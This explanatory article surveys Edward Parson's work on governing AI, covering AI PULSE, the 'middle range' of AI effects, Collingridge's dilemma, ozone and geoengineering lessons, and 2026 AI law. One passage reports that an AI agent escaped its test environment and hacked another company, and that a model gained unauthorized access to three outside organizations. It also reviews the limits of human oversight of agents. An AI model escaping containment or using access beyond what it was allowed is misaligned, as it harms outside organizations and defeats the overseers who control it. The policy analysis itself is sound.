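# Edward A. Parson on governing artificial intelligence and its long-term effects on society

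## Who is Edward Parson, and what did the AI PULSE project study?

Edward A. (Ted) Parson is a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He studies how societies govern technologies whose effects are large and hard to foresee. Most of his work concerns the ozone layer, climate change and solar geoengineering, which covers proposed methods of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. In 2017 he and a colleague, Richard Re, took charge of a new project on artificial intelligence (AI) at UCLA's law school. The project's central idea, which Parson, Re and two co-authors set out in 2019, is that AI could transform societies well before any machine surpasses human intelligence in every area, while people still decide what to build and where to use it.

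### From ozone to AI

Parson studied physics at the University of Toronto and then management science at the University of British Columbia, and earned a doctorate in public policy at Harvard, according to UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability's *Edward Parson*. Justia's directory entry, *Edward A. Parson*, dates the three degrees to 1975, 1981 and 1992. Before his academic career he worked as a classical musician and organized grass-roots environmental groups. He then spent twelve years on the faculty of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government before moving to the University of Michigan, where he held posts in law, natural resources and public policy. He has also worked for or advised the White House science office, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Canada's Privy Council Office and the UN Environment Program. His book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), about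 how countries came to cooperate against ozone loss, won a prize from the International Studies Association.

Parson joined UCLA on July 1, 2012, to help lead its center on climate change and the environment, as Legal Planet's *University of Michigan’s Ted Parson to Join UCLA Law Faculty* (2012) announced. The center is now the Emmett Institute, and he is its faculty director. He also leads a project there on the law of deliberate interventions in the Earth system. UCLA Law's *Earth System Interventions Law and Policy Project* lists these interventions as sunlight reflection, glacier stabilization and large-scale removal of greenhouse gases. Parson has also worked on AI.

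Parson explained how he came to think about AI in *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019), an interview published by Edmonton's Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). His scientific training had left him with a lasting interest in what technology does, what forces change it, and how societies can get its benefits and limit its harms. "That was the bridge to thinking about AI," he said. He also called AI "the weirdest technology in the world" because, in his view, nobody knows what it is.

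### The AI PULSE project

The project took its name from an existing program at the law school, the Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE). PULSE began in 2009, three years before Parson arrived. UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy* names Jennifer Mnookin, the school's dean at the time of the AI grant, as a co-founder of the program.

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the AI work. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017. Parson and Re planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops. Open Philanthropy classed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI, but Parson and Re focused on the nearer term. Parson told Amii that they wanted "reasonably disciplined hooks" on what might happen in five, ten or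 twenty years.

They held a workshop, "AI in Strategic Context", in May 2018, and asked the participants to write for readers outside their own disciplines and to speculate more than they would among peers. An introduction and seven papers went online in March 2019, according to UCLA Law (2019). The papers' methods varied widely. Two contributors used game theory to study how autonomous weapons affect the escalation of crises. Another drew lessons from the long dispute over genetically modified crops, on which the United States and the European Union had reached different policies. Another thought binding regulation of AI unlikely in the near term and proposed "soft law", standards that guide conduct without legal force. The other papers dealt with trade secrecy and bias, algorithms as political objects, regional "technocultures" that make it hard for regulators to agree, and two futures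 in which AI either strengthens or restricts people's power to act for themselves.

A Summer Institute on AI and Society followed in Edmonton from July 21 to 24, 2019, co-sponsored by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* that eighty researchers, professionals and advanced students heard a day of briefings, after which anyone, however junior, could propose a project. The participants took up eight of the twelve proposals, worked on them for a day and a half, and put the results online within weeks in a form the organizers called "half-baked".

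Some of those results are still useful. One group looked at navigation apps, which are designed to shorten each driver's journey. Once many drivers followed the same recommended shortcuts, traffic rose on residential streets. Street planners knew that problem well, but nobody had connected it with the apps until traffic had increased. Two other groups worked on ethical principles for AI. One turned a set of principles into a numerical scoring system. The other criticized a similar EU checklist, arguing that companies would use it to show compliance and that it would rarely lead anyone to drop a project. Another group asked whether AI could serve liberty and equality, and another tried to define "meaningful human control" over automated decisions.

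The project appears to have ended at about the time its grant ran out. eScholarship, the University of California's online archive, holds 18 publications under *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*, all from 2019 and 2020. UCLA founded a separate Institute for Technology, Law and Policy in 2020. *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, an account of the school's AI work that UCLA Law published in 2025 or later, gives that institute the leading role and does not mention AI PULSE. UCLA Law's page on technology law now describes PULSE as a program on new technologies and admissible evidence. PULSE's own page still has an entry for AI PULSE, but there is little sign of current activity.

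### Why AI is hard to govern

The project explained its thinking most fully in the introduction to its workshop papers, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), which Parson and Re wrote with Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, fellows on the project. They begin with two lessons from half a century of research on risky technologies. A technology's effects depend on how people develop and use it, so nobody can assess them by examining the device alone. The effects also tend to become clear only after the technology has gained supporters who resist control, a difficulty that scholars trace to David Collingridge.

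They argue that AI is likely to be worse than other contentious technologies in three respects. First, it is a weakly defined collection of methods, so regulators will struggle to say what an AI law covers. Second, it is foundational, meaning that it changes other technologies, as electricity and the steam engine did. It also changes scientific research, so advances could feed on one another across many fields. Third, it is opaque, because many of its leading methods produce outputs that even experts cannot explain. The authors cite two prominent researchers who compared the state of the field to alchemy.

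The point about definition has held up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of how people use one company's AI, begins its discussion of method by conceding that there is no agreed definition of an "agent". Opacity is more likely to change, because researchers are working directly on explaining these systems, as the 2019 authors acknowledged in a footnote.

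### The middle range

Parson and his co-authors saw most commentary on AI as falling into two clusters. The larger dealt with systems already in use or about to be, and covered issues such as liability when a self-driving car hits someone, possible bias in sentencing algorithms, and privacy. The smaller dealt with existential risk, the possibility that a superintelligent AI could end human life or autonomy. They saw a wide gap between the two, though they acknowledged that work on job losses, social scoring and autonomous weapons already covered part of it.

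Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) give a methodological reason for this gap in the abstract of a research-paper version. People who study present harms have a record to examine. People who study superintelligence can stipulate what the machine is like and reason from there, assuming that its powers would override any political or social conditions. Neither approach works for mid-range effects, because the technology is new and society still shapes what it does. The abstract also suggests that these effects may matter most, given their likelihood, their size and the chance to influence them in advance, though it gives no numbers. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) also recommends attention to the medium- and long-term impacts of near- and medium-term AI capabilities, on much the same grounds that the area is neglected.

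To mark the middle off from the near term, the authors use a test of scale and role. AI products in 2019 were slotting into decisions that somebody already made. They advised or replaced a driver, a pharmacist, a stockbroker, or an organization that the law treats as a single actor, such as a company or a court. The authors regard this as a historical accident, a matter of what was easiest to sell first, and see no reason for it to last. AI enters the middle range when it does one of the following:

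- It does a job that resembles an existing one, but on so large a scale that the effects differ in kind, for example by stripping the people who now decide of their power.
- It steers outcomes that no single actor decides today because they emerge from markets, social norms or relations between states.
- It does things that nobody does at all now, perhaps because nobody could conceive of them or carry them out.

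The middle item is the most original. Nobody decides prices in a competitive market. If an AI system set prices across a whole economy, somebody could be asked to justify them, and somebody could abuse the power to set them.

Human control marks the other end of the middle range. Within this range, AI is "not self-directed or independently volitional", and humans still control its development and deployment "to a substantial degree". The authors add that the practical extent of that control may be ambiguous and that the details matter a lot.

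They offer five examples and say many others would be as plausible. AI might manage economic activity on a larger scale than any present company. It might take over parts of the work of legislatures, agencies, courts or elections, which would change the quality of public services and people's rights against the state. It might disrupt commercial or other competition, and so shift power among individuals, firms and governments. It might give whoever controls it stronger means of influencing people, for purposes ranging from healthier living to what another group's report had called "robust totalitarianism". It might also undermine the beliefs about human beings on which liberal democracy and market economies rest, either by making those beliefs false or by producing convincing fakes that lead people to stop trusting those beliefs.

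The authors sketch each of these in a paragraph or less and don't try to say which is likely or when. They don't assume that the changes would be bad. They expect the first direct effects to be mainly benefits, because new products mostly reach people who choose to buy them. That reasoning doesn't apply in government and other settings without a market, or to effects that spread beyond buyer and seller, and these are the cases that worry them. A company may care about such effects and still lack the knowledge or the authority to deal with them.

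### Studying the people who decide

Because nobody can observe the future, the authors propose studying the decisions people make now to develop an AI capability, to train and test it, and to deploy it for some purpose. They would ask who makes each decision, what they want, what they can do, and how they expect rivals to respond.

In 2019, several of the leading AI firms were rich and secure enough in their markets to fund research with no product in sight. They competed for a small number of gifted researchers, whose curiosity and ambitions therefore influenced what the firms did. Chinese companies worked under varying degrees of state influence, which blurred the line between commercial and geopolitical aims. One major developer was a non-profit with a declared social mission, though the authors could not yet see what difference that made. A list of motives for the medium term would therefore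 have to include profit, political power, fame, the pleasure of solving hard problems, and malice.

This is a sensible starting point, and it suits lawyers, who are used to asking who is responsible. It does not quite fit the authors' own account of the middle range, though, because no one is responsible for some of the effects they most want to understand. When navigation apps sent traffic down side streets, for example, each decision was reasonable and the harm came from the combined effect of those decisions. The authors list "emergent properties" among the things to examine, but their introduction does not show how to use a list of actors to predict what those actors will jointly cause.

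### AI agents and the limits of "human control"

The three-way division has drawn direct and indirect criticism. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* objects to the usual labels because they conflate how advanced a system is with how far off its effects are, when a simple system could have effects that last for generations. Both also lie on a spectrum. The researcher Seth Baum, whose definitions *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts, sorts AI by capability alone: near-term AI exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls loosely between, with some overlap. Part of the objection does not apply to Parson and his co-authors, because they sort AI by what it does in society. But they define the start of their middle range by scale and its end by control, and scale and control need not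 change together.

AI agents show the problem. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. By the test of scale, most agents at the start of 2026 were near-term technology. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent) that came through the interface it sells to other companies. Software engineering, which firms already gave to somebody to do, made up nearly half of them, and no other field exceeded a few percent.

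The same study's findings on control are harder to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. Its longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which seems a fair interpretation. Among tool calls from other companies, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

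Those last figures are less reassuring than they seem. Claude did the classifying, the data come from one company's customers, and human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%). The figures are also old for this field. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Its estimate for the later Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

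A human in the loop may control the goal of a task but have much less control over the means. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person may supervise by setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a payment, watching the work or inspecting the result, and each role gives a different view of the task. Someone who approves a plan, for example, cannot catch a small error in carrying it out.

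Few researchers think closer supervision will solve the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so developers should require human decisions at set points and relax that requirement as an agent proves reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that off-switches and rollbacks may fail when agents act very fast or do things nobody can undo, and that close oversight costs money and defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. If they are right, people could lose control of agents even while their approval is still required.

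The Edmonton workgroup on meaningful human control had noticed part of this in 2019. The group set out to specify what such control required, using weapons, aviation and medicine as cases, but found that it first had to ask why people wanted it. Human control can help a system handle surprises and keeps somebody accountable, but it can also slow the system down and introduce human error. The group thought the right amount would vary by field.

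Read strictly, the far boundary of the middle range still holds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which grades autonomy in five levels, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But two incidents in the summer of 2026 fit the scheme badly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival AI platform that employs Mitchell and Ghosh, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both systems were under human control in the sense that humans had developed them and set them to work, but not in the sense that mattered to the organizations they broke into. Yet the test of scale would place these systems in the near term, because the incidents were nowhere near existential.

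"Still under human control" therefore roughly describes who builds and deploys AI, but it doesn't clearly separate one class of risk from another, because control comes in degrees and can fail in small systems as well as large ones. Anthropic's worst case has no sharp line either. The Decoder reports that the company fears that if AI systems improve themselves without human help, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

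This supports the advice to study actors and decisions more than it supports the boundary. People decided how tightly to seal those test environments and how many approvals an agent may skip. The EU's AI Office has put such questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first trial of the EU's AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, insisted that AI "must remain under human direction", but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the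 companies' replies in early December. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

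## Can a technology be controlled before its harms are known?

The European Commission began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations. Regulators often act late, and the British scholar David Collingridge gave a structural reason for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology's course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

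Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite this knowledge-control dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's argument. His answer was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He favored many small units over a few giant ones, and low fixed costs where nobody could tell in advance what a mistake would cost. He treated long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure as warning signs, and looked for them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also distrusted experts, whom he thought too optimistic and too close to the large organizations that commission their work. He did not explain who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

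AI is a mixed case by these standards. A company can take less than a day to change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But the data centers behind the model take years to plan and build and cost billions of dollars, and their owners need the revenue.

### Why some risks are easier to manage

Parson thinks the dilemma is serious but not absolute. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he attributes it to a mismatch between an innovation's benefits, which tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, and its harms, which tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. But control is possible, since countries have cut air pollution and made flying safe. Parson therefore considers separately how well people understand a risk and how able they are to act on it. Good understanding can make up for a limited ability to act, and vice versa. He identifies three kinds of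 risk that societies have managed fairly well.

In the most common kind of case, a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism. A new factory process, for example, still uses energy and gives off known pollutants. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Controls still come late, as when Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. But it gets easier to show that the pollution matters as the number of cars grows, and that controls are affordable as engineers improve the equipment. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

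Rare disasters in complex systems, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, are manageable for a different reason. The risks are poorly understood, because the systems are hard to model and serious failures are too rare to learn much from. But control is still strong, because a few competent organizations run the facilities and almost nobody opposes strict safety in principle. Engineers and managers can build precaution into the equipment, training and daily routine, perhaps more than they would if they understood the risk perfectly.

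Scientific research can also carry extreme risks. In the early 1970s some biologists feared the release of organisms with recombined DNA, and physicists later argued over whether a particle collider could set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of either. But public agencies fund much of this research and can suspend it, and the scientists belong to small networks where they can debate the danger in detail. The DNA work paused and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson concedes that luck may explain these outcomes more than good management does.

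That concession applies more widely. Parson chose these cases because they turned out well and then explained why, but did not test the explanation on other cases. He doesn't present the groups as complete or sharply distinct. They are most useful for suggesting questions to ask about a new technology.

### Chernobyl and coal

Parson defends the claim that nuclear power has been a success by comparing its worst accident with an ordinary year of burning coal. Roughly 35 people died soon after the 1986 fire and meltdown at Chernobyl. The United Nations projected about 4,000 early cancer deaths among some five million people who received lower doses of radiation. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004.

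Parson then imagines the United States replacing its coal stations with Chernobyl-style reactors run by Soviet operators. Coal killed 13,200 people a year and a Chernobyl-style disaster would kill about 4,000, so the country could have up to three such disasters a year and still lose fewer lives than it lost to coal. He says the switch would save thousands of lives, but at three disasters a year the saving would be closer to 1,100.

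The figure of three disasters a year also depends heavily on which estimates are used. Parson notes that estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely and that an earlier UN figure was 10,000, which would reduce the three to one. Using the coal figure for 2004 would raise it to five.

The comparison shows that people tolerate a large, familiar, scattered harm while fearing a smaller, more dramatic one, but it counts only deaths. In Parson's own account of Fukushima, the Japanese reactor failure of 2011, projected radiation deaths among the public round to zero, while the evacuation led to about fifty deaths and disrupted whole communities. A fuller comparison would include such disruption, abandoned land, non-fatal illness, and coal's contribution to climate change. The toll would also depend on how many people lived near the reactors. The comparison leaves out nuclear waste and the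 diversion of material to weapons, which Parson regards as the most serious unresolved risks.

Nobody can do this calculation for AI, because there is no agreed count of its harms and no record of its worst accident. Fear and damage can diverge for AI too, but the nuclear case doesn't show whether people fear AI too much or too little. Nuclear power's low death toll doesn't justify less caution about AI, because it came partly from precautions that public fear made politically easy to adopt.

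### Where AI falls

Parson's harder cases also form three groups. In one, scientists discover a new way that a product causes harm after it is in wide use. This happened with smog from car exhaust, pesticides that build up in animals, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that destroy ozone. Honest scientific doubt then mixes with doubt raised by people who have money at stake.

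In another group, the harm depends mostly on how people respond. Smartphones affect road safety because people use them while driving, and the prospect of cheap geoengineering might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Rules on the technology itself may not prevent these harms, but rules on behavior are harder to enforce and more likely to limit people's freedom. Parson cites the history of firearms control as an example.

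The last group is diffuse technologies that share one name. A law aimed at the name may cover harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Parson lists AI in this group, alongside nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms. Later he includes it among advances likely to produce more risks that depend on social response. The article thus places AI in two of its three groups of hard cases, but only in passing and without analyzing it separately. Parson and colleagues were more direct in 2019, when they called the tension "clearly applicable" to AI and cited the 2016 article.

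Some risks from AI are not among the hard cases, however. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does a familiar kind of damage by a new means. The 2026 break-ins also happened during testing, so they resemble the research risks that Parson thought relatively easy to control. But his reasons for optimism about research mostly don't apply here. Public funding gave governments leverage over DNA research and particle physics, whereas private companies do much of the leading work on AI and are racing one another.

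### Acting early and revising later

Parson argues that if waiting for better knowledge is too dangerous, governments have to change how they assess and control risks. Risk assessors should consider possibilities they cannot yet test, including how people might want to use a new capability, but keep their speculation disciplined and state their uncertainty explicitly. Regulators should be willing to act before they know exactly what control is needed, even if they sometimes control too much. They might restrict particular uses in advance, or limit research likely to create dangerous capabilities.

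Parson's example is a gene-editing kit that cost about $200 in 2016. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, a government can do little about it, so it has to act before then if it acts at all. AI models that anyone can download raise the same difficulty, though he does not make that comparison.

Early controls will often be wrong, so Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redraw them. He would delegate more of that work, including some power to decide what a rule covers, to technically competent bodies. Collingridge wanted the technologies, rather than the controls, to be easy to correct. Parson's approach also depends on the kind of expert Collingridge distrusted.

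Parson admits that the approach has serious drawbacks. Companies would need a way to challenge decisions, and voters would have less direct say over rules that technical bodies write. He defends it on the grounds that existing regulation looks increasingly ineffectual and the main alternative on offer is prohibition. That is a fair argument for acting early, but it doesn't settle who would oversee the experts.

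### Ozone: rules that produced knowledge

Parson finds a more hopeful case in ozone protection, and his work on it led to his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25%, whatever the price. A National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Governments agreed to 50% cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and within fifteen years international ozone controls had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

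Parson credits much of that to a panel of technical experts, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), he describes how its organizers set up small groups for each use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration and solvents, and recruited mainly from companies that used the chemicals. The companies sent good people because the treaty had already committed them to cuts and they needed help. The groups found ways to cut further, and governments used their findings to tighten the limits, so the early rules led to much of the knowledge behind the later ones.

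Parson names three conditions for success:

- The problem must be focused, but too hard for one company to solve alone.
- The participants must know enough about one another's work to catch a biased claim, and have different enough interests to want to.
- They must have something to gain from the process, but not so much that they hide what they know.

Other writers give the panel less credit. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes the treaty's success partly to the simplicity of the problem, which had available substitutes and involved few parties. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes began long before the treaty and made it easier to pass. Parson's answer to the first point is that the same problem had produced ten years of deadlock. The second point is compatible with his account, because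 early substitutes may have made the 1987 target possible and the panel may have helped governments go beyond it.

The 2002 article does not discuss AI. As with CFCs, though, companies hold much of the expertise, and a firm legal deadline might persuade them to share it. But the two cases differ greatly. Governments could measure CFCs by weight and aim for zero, while AI has no single quantity to cut and no substitute to switch to. AI developers also compete on the methods they would have to reveal, and Parson found that experts stopped sharing when they expected a panel's findings to decide whether particular firms succeeded or failed. A panel on a narrow task, such as keeping agents inside a test environment, would be more likely to succeed, because every developer needs to do it.

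### Climate: knowledge without control

Climate change shows that knowing about a harm may not be enough to get it controlled. Parson pointed out in 2016 that scientists had understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and he attributed most of the later "controversy" to interests opposed to controls. Better evidence about AI's harms might meet the same resistance.

In 2002 Parson had also blamed the way experts studied solutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed ways to cut emissions much as it assessed atmospheric science, with large teams drawn mainly from universities and governments. The results were too broad to help a policymaker or an engineer. He proposed separate panels on problems such as steelmaking and vehicle efficiency, along with a modest carbon price to get companies' attention.

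Splitting a broad problem into parts makes sense for AI too. But AI's harms can't be measured on a common scale, as emissions from different industries can, so we would learn little about the rest of the problem from progress on one part.

Other writers have linked climate and AI more directly. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) recommends a framework that accounts for harms that spread as people reuse and adapt AI-generated content and code. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends periodic review, as Parson does, and adds that companies may find ways around a rule.

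### Geoengineering: limits at both ends

Solar geoengineering is a closer parallel to AI than ozone is, because debate about it began before anyone had used it on a large scale. In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013), Parson and Keith wanted to allow small experiments without letting them lead to attempts to cool the planet. They proposed two thresholds based on how much an experiment would change the Earth's energy balance, averaged over the globe and a year. A moratorium would cover experiments above about 0.01 watts per square meter. Useful research below about 0.000001 watts per square meter could proceed if scientists announced their plans, disclosed the results and followed environmental rules.

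The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, and Parson and Keith deliberately left the range between them open. They expected few scientists to want experiments of that size, and thought agreement at the two ends was more urgent. They also insisted on government authority, because a privately funded project could escape scientific review. In 2012 one such project spread 100 metric tons of iron-rich dust in the Pacific, apparently without the Canadian authorities' knowledge.

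The philosopher Clive Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, objects that physical thresholds miss the main dangers, because many small experiments could together build a constituency that is hard to stop, or give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. Parson and Keith wanted more oversight than he suggests, since they asked for some new requirements even on the smallest experiments. But his main objection is sound. It is Collingridge's point about entrenchment, and Parson's 2016 article lists the effect on emissions cuts among risks that depend on social response.

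Parson and Keith say nothing about AI. The closest equivalent to their measure might be the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to count but a poor guide to what people will do with the result. They could ask scientists to give up large geoengineering experiments because those experiments had no present scientific purpose, whereas AI companies make their largest models to sell them. Parson and Keith also thought that governments were then more worried about geoengineering than hopeful of gaining an advantage from it, and they warned that cooperation could become much harder if that changed. Rivalry between states over AI is already well under way.

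### AI law in 2026

The EU tried to act early by adopting the AI Act in 2024. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI had disclosed its agent's break-in the month before. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it has an exemption for research and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may still be able to treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research.

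This illustrates the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. Lawmakers had to guess where harm would come from, and they may have exempted the area where it appeared. There are good reasons to protect research, but Parson had identified it as a point where governments might need to intervene. The episode also supports his call for rules that regulators can revise, because otherwise a court may have to decide what "research" means long after the technology has changed.

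The United States has been slower to legislate. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. By December there were three proposals that were more ambitious, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

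Collingridge would have expected control to get harder as the industry grew. But so far the proposals have become stronger, and none of the three would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the dilemma, because drafting a tough bill is easier than passing one, and companies will have more reason to resist as a vote gets closer.

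*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma and questions whether they still hold. The assumption about time looks especially weak for AI. Collingridge pictured a technology that starts out flexible and poorly understood and ends up well understood and entrenched. But AI companies release new models before anyone fully understands the old ones, so each release brings back some of the ignorance, while the companies, their investors and their customers stay in place. Governments can therefore face a technology that is poorly understood and entrenched at the same time.

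In the meantime, the US executive branch has acted without a new statute. A White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. Officials can revise a deadline like that quickly, as Parson would want, but a later administration could also drop it. Most of the ozone panel's experts came from affected companies, but Parson argued that they kept one another's claims in check because they had similar expertise and conflicting interests. An auditor working alone for one developer would not have other experts checking its claims in this way.

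## Could AI spread wealth and power more widely, or run an economy?

Parson has asked what it would take for AI to do a great deal of good. At the 2019 summer institute in Edmonton, he and five others noticed that writers described AI dystopias in detail but were usually vague about AI's benefits. So in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019), they imagined a future with more liberty and equality and worked back to what it would require. Energy planners developed this method, called backcasting.

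The group's hope had a historical basis. Early supporters of market capitalism expected it to make people more equal as well as freer, because it would weaken the aristocracy. Industrial machinery then favored large firms, and wealth became concentrated until governments and new organizations such as labor unions countered the trend. The group wanted to know whether AI could bring about the equality and freedom those early supporters had expected. They called their answer speculative and incomplete, "the output of just two days of discussions".

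### Robust decisions and loyal assistants

Most automated systems choose the action that scores highest on a single measure, called the objective function, under a single description of the world. The group preferred robust decision-making, which seeks a choice that works acceptably across many possible futures. Suppose a city must choose between two transit plans. Plan A scores 10 if the population grows and 0 if it doesn't, while Plan B scores 6 either way. A system that puts the chance of growth at 70% picks Plan A, because its average score is 7. But if the city counts any score below 5 as a failure, a robust method picks Plan B.

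The same method can handle disagreement about values if the two scores stand for the views of two sets of residents instead of two futures. The group hoped the method would make automated decisions fairer, though they said nobody had yet tried it in AI. Someone would still have to decide what counts as acceptable and whose values to include.

Their other proposal was to build AI agents that serve only their users, within limits set by the interests of others. In 2019 the best-known systems belonged to companies with power over the people who used them, as Uber had over its drivers. The group thought these systems served users only as far as doing so helped the company. The proposed agents would bargain for their users, explain users' legal rights and advise them on personal decisions. Drivers could share an agent that negotiated with several ride companies at once.

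Loyalty is hard to define, because what people want at a given moment may not be good for them. The group wanted the assistant to act like "a wise parent or friend". The user would keep final authority but face some resistance before overriding its advice. The assistant would also have to refuse some requests. For example, it should help a user find a secluded place for a picnic, but refuse if the user wanted the place for a murder.

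OpenAI publicly describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing for users' benefit rather than revenue, which is close to what the 2019 group wanted. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October, lists "faithfulness to human intent" among five core values. However, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. If a shop builds a sales assistant on an OpenAI model, the shop's instructions can therefore limit what the assistant does for a shopper, whereas the 2019 group wanted an assistant that put the shopper first.

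OpenAI is more cautious than the group about overruling people for their own good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it decides for itself what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it. That rule seems safer while companies control the assistants, because a company that can resist users' impulses for their benefit could use the same power to serve itself.

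### What stands in the way

The group expected data to be a problem even if the design worked. Companies record what people click on and buy, but there is much less data on whether those choices were good for them. Raising capital would be another problem, because a system that passes its gains to users won't make its investors rich. The group cited OpenAI, which had set up a for-profit company after failing to raise enough money as a non-profit. They suggested starting with philanthropy, crowdfunding and open-source development, and later relying on subscriptions, fees or co-operatives, but they ruled out advertising.

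Established companies could also sell attractive rival products at a loss until the newcomer failed. The group's most inventive answer was an AI business that competes as hard as it can at first but is bound in advance to license its inventions freely after a set date.

Spreading wealth more widely would weaken one incentive to innovate, the prospect of large profits. The group expected AI to take over much routine invention, and people to do the more ambitious work because they enjoy it or believe in it. This motivation is plausible for mathematics or music, but less so for a product that needs billions of dollars of equipment before anyone knows whether it will sell.

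### A century of argument about planning

In *Max*, Parson (2020) went much further and asked whether AI could run an entire economy better than markets do. Max is an imaginary AI system, used as a thought experiment about the middle range, in which AI transforms society while people still control it.

The underlying dispute began after the Russian Revolution. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that central planners could not calculate what resources were worth. The pro-market website Human Progress illustrates this with a planner who must choose whether to send steel to railways or hospitals. Without owners bidding for the steel, no market price shows which use is more valuable.

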